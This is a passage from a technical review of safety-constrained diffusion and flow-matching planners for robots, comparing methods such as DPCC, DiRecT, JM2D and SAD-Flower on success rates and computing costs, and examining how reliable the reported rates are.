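| DPCC, plan changed least, tightened | 70 | 70 | 57.5 | 65 |
| DPCC, plan closest to the previous one, tightened | 85 | 45 | 12.5 | 35 |
| DPCC, random plan, tightened | 70 | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Projection at the end only, tightened | 70 | 75 | 60 | 70 |
| CoBL-Diffusion | 5 | 10 | 77.5 | 80 |

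D-SafeMPC performed best in all three scenes with moving obstacles, but DPCC did slightly better with static ones. The version of DPCC that stays closest to its previous plan did especially badly among moving obstacles, possibly because it kept following a route that an obstacle was about to block.

Sayar and colleagues ran only 20 trials per planner, so the lead of 90 over 80 percent with static obstacles is a difference of two trials. Twenty pass-or-fail trials can't produce a rate of 87.5 or 92.5 percent, so the number of trials in the second and third scenes with moving obstacles is unclear.

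The same model, trained only in simulation, also controlled a physical Franka arm among static obstacles. Sayar and colleagues reduced the arm's speed and other dynamic limits to 5 percent of their normal values to keep controller errors small. They report no success or violation rates for this test. The test shows that the planner can run on real hardware, but slowing the arm so much largely removed the tracking error that makes safe plans fail.

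### Changing route between plans

Frequent replanning can also make a robot switch back and forth between routes. Each plan may look reasonable, but the combined motion may take the robot to a place from which a safe plan is hard to find. DPCC's rules for choosing a plan are meant to prevent this switching.

The planner in *P3* (Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz, 2026) keeps a group of plans from one control step to the next. At each step, it moves the plans forward by one step, adds some noise, and denoises them again. It gives more weight to plans with fewer violations but never pushes a plan out of an obstacle. Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz tested it on the three DPCC layouts and on a fourth, a narrow corridor with four forbidden zones. In the corridor, the robot reached the goal without a violation in 35 percent of runs with 16 new plans at every step, 6 percent with one kept plan, and 99 percent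 with 16 kept plans. If a single kept plan is unsafe, the planner has no alternative, and new plans may all miss the safe route.

The calculation behind this result is simple. Suppose that the only safe route appears in 1 percent of the model's samples. The planner then needs 69 new plans to have an even chance of finding it at one step, because

$$1 - 0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$$

With four new plans, the number DPCC uses, the chance is about 4 percent. A plan that already follows the rare route can stay on it if the route differs enough from the others and the planner adds only moderate noise.

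These results do not apply directly to DPCC, because its projection can turn an unsafe sample into a safe plan, while P3 can only choose among the samples the model produces.

Choosing the wrong plan can also cancel out an improvement in the planner. Pei and colleagues trained a driving planner to generate better candidates but left the selection rule unchanged. The best candidate's average score rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the average score of the candidate the car executed fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The scores measure overall driving quality, so they don't show how many extra violations a poor choice causes.

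### How reliable the rates are

In all of these comparisons, the developers of a new planner ran the older planners themselves, and their results did not always match the original ones. On Hopper, SafeDiffuser scored 43.0 in its own paper and SafeFlowMatcher scored 91.7 in its own (both multiplied by 100 to match the scale used by Jang and colleagues), but Jang and colleagues measured only 16.6 and 13.5. The developers of SafeFlowMatcher took part in both their own study and Jang's, so a stricter height constraint is a more likely reason than carelessness. It may have made the new test much harder for planners of this kind.

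In the warehouse, Jang and colleagues replaced the usual barrier corrections of SafeDiffuser, SafeFM and SafeFlowMatcher with a simpler projection of each waypoint, so the results there are weak evidence about the original methods. The re-run of DPCC by Sayar and colleagues also differs from the original. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate with static obstacles from 90 to 70 percent in their test but doubled it in the original experiments. With 20 trials, chance could explain that drop, but the re-run does not confirm that a margin always helps.

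A smaller problem with the driving comparison is that the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same scenes. The rival methods' collision rates, such as 74.29 and 81.43 percent, correspond to whole numbers of collisions in 70 scenes but not in 68, while PC-Diffuser's 10.29 percent corresponds to 7 collisions in 68. A difference of two scenes could not account for a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

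Small samples also limit what a result of zero violations can show. If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

SafeStreamingFlow had no violations in 100 Hopper runs, but its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or one run in 33. Since a run lasts at most eight seconds, that would be a violation about every four and a half minutes of hopping. D-SafeMPC's perfect result in one scene, if it rests on 20 trials, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The same kind of calculation puts PC-Diffuser's true collision rate on its difficult scenes between roughly 5 and 20 percent.

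Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. The result would still apply only to the simulator, obstacles and starting positions in the test. Results also vary between trained models, and repeated runs of one model don't measure that variation. Pei and colleagues use a better design for comparing planners, training each one five times and comparing the results scene by scene so that no planner benefits from an easier set of scenes.

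## When to correct during denoising, and what the correction costs

A planner can start correcting the trajectory at the first denoising step, when it is mostly noise, or wait until it resembles a path. Starting early leaves the model more steps to adjust the rest of the plan. However, constraints on a finished path need not hold for a noisy one, and enforcing them too early can make the model's predictions worse.

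### The case for correcting before the last step

A planner that corrects only the finished plan may have to fix several problems at once, such as a new obstacle blocking the route or two robots reaching the same corner at the same time.

*DiRecT* compares correction during and after denoising for teams of 4 to 20 robots whose paths the planner generates together. A solver corrects the paths to keep the robots apart, clear of obstacles and under a speed limit. One version of the planner runs the solver once, on the finished paths. The other, also called DiRecT, runs it at each of the last 50 of 100 denoising steps. Each version generated 128 samples for each of 100 sets of starting positions. In the Highways scene the robots circle a central block, and in Conveyor they pass through two narrow corridors.

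| Scene | Robots | Speed limit | Safe samples, solver run once | Safe samples, DiRecT | Time, solver run once | Time, DiRecT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 4 | low | 76.7% | 100.0% | 2.5 s | 28.5 s |
| Highways | 8 | low | 30.9% | 100.0% | 3.5 s | 40.4 s |
| Highways | 8 | high | 99.8% | 100.0% | 4.9 s | 54.3 s |
| Highways | 20 | low | 0.0% | 95.2% | 10.4 s | 126.8 s |
| Conveyor | 20 | low | 1.2% | 72.4% | 9.1 s | 97.8 s |
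| Conveyor | 20 | high | 75.0% | 87.3% | 9.2 s | 98.1 s |

Running the solver once was enough for eight robots with a high speed limit, but it almost always failed for twenty robots with a low one.

The two versions followed the traffic pattern in the training data about equally well, so a single late correction did not push the paths noticeably further from the learned behaviour. With twenty robots and the low speed limit, both scored 0.99 out of 1 in Highways, and they scored 0.81 and 0.82 in Conveyor. The versions differed in whether the solver succeeded. The solver runs for a fixed number of iterations and may stop with some violations left. DiRecT calls it 50 times, on samples that the earlier calls have already improved. A longer final run might close part of the gap in solver success.

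### Why safe plans look unsafe when noisy

Per-step projection enforces the constraints on the noisy trajectory at every denoising step, although only the finished plan needs to satisfy them. According to *DiRecT*, this restricts denoising more than necessary.

Suppose positions are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a safe plan keeps eight states at 0.9, while the constraint requires at least 0.7. Halfway through the noise schedule, where $\bar\alpha_i = 0.5$, the noise added in training turns each state into a random number with mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.71. Each noisy state then satisfies the constraint only about 46 percent of the time, and all eight do so about 0.2 percent of the time. Projecting the noisy states onto the constraint therefore gives the network an input that almost never occurred in training, even though the original plan was safe.

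The mismatch is worse for constraints on the dynamics. At the same noise level, independent noise typically separates two neighbouring states by about 1, half the width of the whole range. *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* attributes the harm from DPCC's early projections to this mismatch, because the network had learned to denoise infeasible trajectories.

### Correcting the estimated final plan

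DiRecT applies the constraints to the network's current estimate of the finished plan, as PC-Diffuser does with its speed filter. Each corrected denoising step has four parts:

1. Take an ordinary denoising step to get a noisy array $\bar\tau^{i-1}$.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean plan $\hat\tau^0$ behind this array.
3. Find the safe plan $\tau^*$ closest to $\hat\tau^0$. The solver can also weigh in a cost, such as path length.
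4. Shift the noisy array by the same correction, scaled to the noise level:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \bar\tau^{i-1} + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\,\big(\tau^* - \hat\tau^0\big)$$

Suppose a noisy position is −0.3 and the network estimates that the clean position is 0.6, but the constraint requires 0.8. With $\bar\alpha_{i-1} = 0.5$, DiRecT moves the noisy position by $0.71 \times 0.2 \approx 0.14$, to −0.16. Ordinary projection would move the noisy position to 0.8. A clean value of 0.8 with the same noise would give −0.16, so DiRecT changes the plan without changing the noise.

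DiRecT comes from stochastic optimal control, which is used here to find the smallest pushes that steer the denoising process to a required end state. The total squared push measures how far the corrected process departs from the learned one. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so DiRecT optimizes only one step ahead and approximates how a push changes the estimate of the clean trajectory.

After the last denoising step, the planner returns the solver's plan directly, so the plan is safe if the last solver run succeeds. A single projection at the end gives the same guarantee. Earlier corrections don't strengthen this guarantee, but they reduce how much the last solver run has to correct.

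In the main test, the planner generated one plan for the Large maze with added obstacles, and a tracking controller followed it without replanning. The narrow version of the maze leaves less room to pass. Every corrected planner also received a linear dynamics model fitted to the training data.

| Planner | Broad: safe runs | Broad: score | Broad: time | Narrow: safe runs | Narrow: score | Narrow: time |
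|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 s | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 s |
| Guidance on the clean estimate | 4% | 1.59 | 3.6 s | 0% | 1.62 | 3.6 s |
| Projection of the noisy array | 22% | 1.12 | 46 s | 78% | 0.16 | 113 s |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 52% | 0.91 | 487 s | 37% | 1.16 | 1,424 s |
| DiRecT | 97% | 1.50 | 18 s | 94% | 1.62 | 98 s |

The comparison with projection is the most useful because both planners took 32 denoising steps, corrected the last 16 and used the same solver. Correcting the clean estimate gave far safer runs and was also faster in the broad maze. In the narrow maze, projection kept 78 percent of runs safe, but its low score means the ball rarely reached the goal. DiRecT also minimized path length, which plain projection does not do, and this may account for some of the gap.

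In the Avoiding task, DiRecT reached the goal safely in all 100 runs, and sampling took 0.69 seconds. Projecting the noisy array kept 77 percent of runs safe, and sampling took 1.37 seconds. Guidance never reached the goal when its gradient was taken at the noisy array, but it kept 88 percent of runs safe when the gradient was taken at the clean estimate. This fits the objection to judging noisy trajectories, although the two kinds of guidance did equally badly in the mazes.

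The choice mattered less when the safe set was convex. In a task where two simulated agents push a block under a speed limit, projecting the noisy array and correcting the clean estimate both kept the agents under the limit every time. Their task scores were 0.89 and 0.92, a small difference given the spread of about 0.2.

### Choosing among complete candidates

Projection can also commit a plan to the wrong safe region. In the two-region example from *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, the training data form a ring in the plane that overlaps only one of the two safe regions. Early in denoising, noise may put a sample closer to the region without data. Projection then moves it there, and later projections keep it there. All 64 projected samples satisfied the constraint, but 31 lay far outside the training data.

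The proposed remedy, JM2D, never moves a sample directly onto the constraint set. At each noise level it completes the denoising many times from the current array, without any correction, and checks the finished candidates. If $w_j$ is 1 for a safe candidate $\tau^{(j)}$ and 0 for an unsafe one, the planner replaces the network's clean estimate with

$$\bar\tau^0 = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\tau^{(j)}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

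and takes the next denoising step towards this average. The constraint needs no gradient, so a pass-or-fail collision check is enough. In the ring example, 60 of 64 samples were safe and close to the data.

JM2D can also denoise a plan together with a backup manoeuvre and give weight only to compatible pairs. The researchers compared it with RAIL, which checks a finished plan against the same type of backup, in a maze whose walls were thickened after training. JM2D reached the goal safely in 94 percent of 50 runs and RAIL in 90 percent, a difference of two runs. The filter intervened at 24 percent of steps with JM2D and 52 percent with RAIL. With a weaker backup that could accelerate only left and down, the success rates were 88 percent for JM2D and 60 percent for RAIL. Joint sampling therefore helps most when the backup can repair only some plans.

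A separate test used the Avoiding task, with DPCC's three layouts and a new cluttered one. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal safely.

| Planner | Top left | Top right | Both | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPCC | 87 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| SafeDiffuser | 15 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient guidance | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| JM2D | 77 | 83 | 84 | 75 |

DPCC averaged 75 percent on the first three layouts in this comparison but 98 percent in its own paper, so the re-run may have put it at a disadvantage. The comparison paper attributes DPCC's failure in the cluttered layout to its safety margin, which closed the narrow gaps. Testing DPCC without the margin would have shown how much of the failure came from projecting noisy arrays.

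JM2D's constraint check was much less useful on poorly denoised candidate trajectories. When only the number of denoising steps before the check varied, the average success rate over the four layouts rose from 5 percent with 0 steps to 37 percent with 1, 46 percent with 2, 70 percent with 5 and 77 percent with 10.

DiRecT did well despite using a rough one-step estimate. It corrects only during the second half of denoising, when such estimates are better, and its solver can move a plan into the safe set even if no candidate is there. JM2D depends on the model to generate at least some safe candidates. Even then it does not guarantee a safe result, so it needs a final optimization step for any plan that still breaks a constraint.

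### Waiting before the correction starts

A simpler way to handle the noise problem is to skip correction early in sampling. SafeDiffuser can apply its barrier only in the last ten steps, and SAD-Flower leaves its controller off until time $T_0$. Huang and colleagues tested different values of $T_0$ in a maze. Even a short delay gave high rewards, and longer delays sometimes raised them further, with slightly larger dynamic consistency errors.

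The planned states and actions stayed within their limits at every correction start time $T_0$ tested, as expected from SAD-Flower's correction schedule. With $c = 0.5$ and $T_0 = 0.9$, the bound on any remaining violation shrinks by a factor of $e^{45}$ by $t = 0.99$. In practice, a late start leaves fewer numerical steps for the same correction. Using more steps raised the reward but took more computation.

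On Hopper, a sampling step took 0.06 seconds with SAD-Flower, which solves a quadratic program, and 4.24 seconds with the fastest version of DPCC, which uses a general solver. SAD-Flower was about 70 times faster than that version and about 100 times faster than the slowest. These ratios depend heavily on the task, since DPCC needed only about 80 milliseconds per action in its own Avoiding experiments.

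### Removing unsafe routes before sampling

The planner in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* makes no safety correction during denoising. Before any planning, it builds a map of the training data:

1. A network sorts the recorded states into a fixed number of clusters, which become the nodes of a graph.
2. An edge connects two nodes if the recordings contain a motion from one to the other within a fixed number of steps.
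3. Each edge has a cost that combines its length with how rarely the recorded robot made that move.

When a new constraint appears, the planner deletes every node whose representative states break it and finds the shortest remaining route to the goal. A diffusion model then fills in a short path between each pair of neighbouring nodes on that route.

The paper supports its warning about strong safety gradients with a theorem on "manifold rupture". Roughly, a sample is expected to drift further from the data when the safety gradient outweighs the model's learned pull toward the data. This condition can hold only for a sample that is already some distance from the data, so the theorem does not explain how a sample first leaves the data.

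A second theorem concerns splitting the plan into $M$ segments. It assumes that the segments are independent and that each one wanders randomly between its fixed endpoints. If $H$ is the length of the plan, $\sigma$ the size of the random error and $\delta$ the smallest clearance along the route, then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2 H}\right)$$

Splitting does not always improve this bound. With $2\delta^2/(\sigma^2 H) = 0.2$, the right-hand side is above 1 for 10 segments, so the bound is uninformative, but it falls to about 0.73 for 20 segments and 0.03 for 40.

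In 100 runs in the Large maze with random starts and goals and one unsafe region, the planner reached the goal without a collision 98 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 50 percent for earlier planners. Its paths stayed at least 0.77 from the unsafe region, while SafeDiffuser's clearance was 0.01. The wider clearance leaves room for tracking error, which helps explain the higher success rate.

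The safety check covers only the nodes, so a segment between two safe nodes could still pass through a small obstacle. If deleting nodes disconnects the start from the goal, the planner has no route, even if the robot could fit past the obstacle. The graph also contains only recorded moves, so it is less useful when a constraint requires a new kind of motion.

### What the corrections cost

Computing time depends on how many corrections a planner makes and how hard each one is. SafeDiffuser takes about a second to plan a whole maze path when it computes corrections with a simple formula, but it took hundreds of seconds in the *DiRecT* test, where a general solver also enforced the dynamics. Planners can save time by correcting fewer steps or, like SafeStreamingFlow, by correcting each state only once. SAD-Flower takes 0.06 seconds per corrected step, which is faster than DPCC, but the same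 step takes 0.01 seconds without a correction. If its controller acted during half of 100 steps, a plan would take about 3.5 seconds instead of 1, which is too slow for a robot that replans several times a second.

JM2D's computing time goes into evaluating the network. With $N$ denoising steps, ordinary sampling evaluates the network $N$ times, while JM2D needs $N(N+1)/2$ rounds of evaluation, each covering all its candidates. Its real-robot demonstration used 25 steps and 128 candidates, which gives 325 rounds and 41,600 trajectory evaluations per plan, although a graphics processor can run each round in parallel. These extra evaluations keep the plan close to what the model would have produced without correction. Projection needs far fewer evaluations and can reach safe regions that the model never samples, but its plans may end up far from the training data.

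Some lost reward is unavoidable. In the mazes, the added obstacles left open routes to the goal, and both DiRecT and SAD-Flower scored about as well as uncorrected Diffuser or better. On Hopper, by contrast, a height limit conflicts directly with the hopping that earns the reward. Huang and colleagues lowered the ceiling in two steps:

| Ceiling | SAD-Flower: reward | SafeDiffuser: reward | Decision Diffuser: reward | Decision Diffuser: height above ceiling |
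|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

SAD-Flower obeyed every ceiling but lost most of its reward, while Decision Diffuser kept a high reward by breaking the limit. With the ceiling at 1.4, SafeDiffuser earned more reward than SAD-Flower, but its plans exceeded the ceiling by 0.12 on average.

This steep fall also affects the comparison with DPCC, which earned a reward of 0.61 on Hopper against SAD-Flower's 0.93. Huang and colleagues suggest that DPCC lost reward by optimizing too early, before the samples had any structure. However, DPCC planned against the tightened ceiling of 1.5, while SAD-Flower planned against 1.6. SAD-Flower's reward fell from 0.93 at a ceiling of 1.6 to 0.26 at 1.4, and linear interpolation gives about 0.6 at 1.5. The lower ceiling could therefore explain nearly all of the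 gap. Running both planners with the same ceiling would separate the two causes, and training a policy under each ceiling would show how much reward a safe robot can earn.
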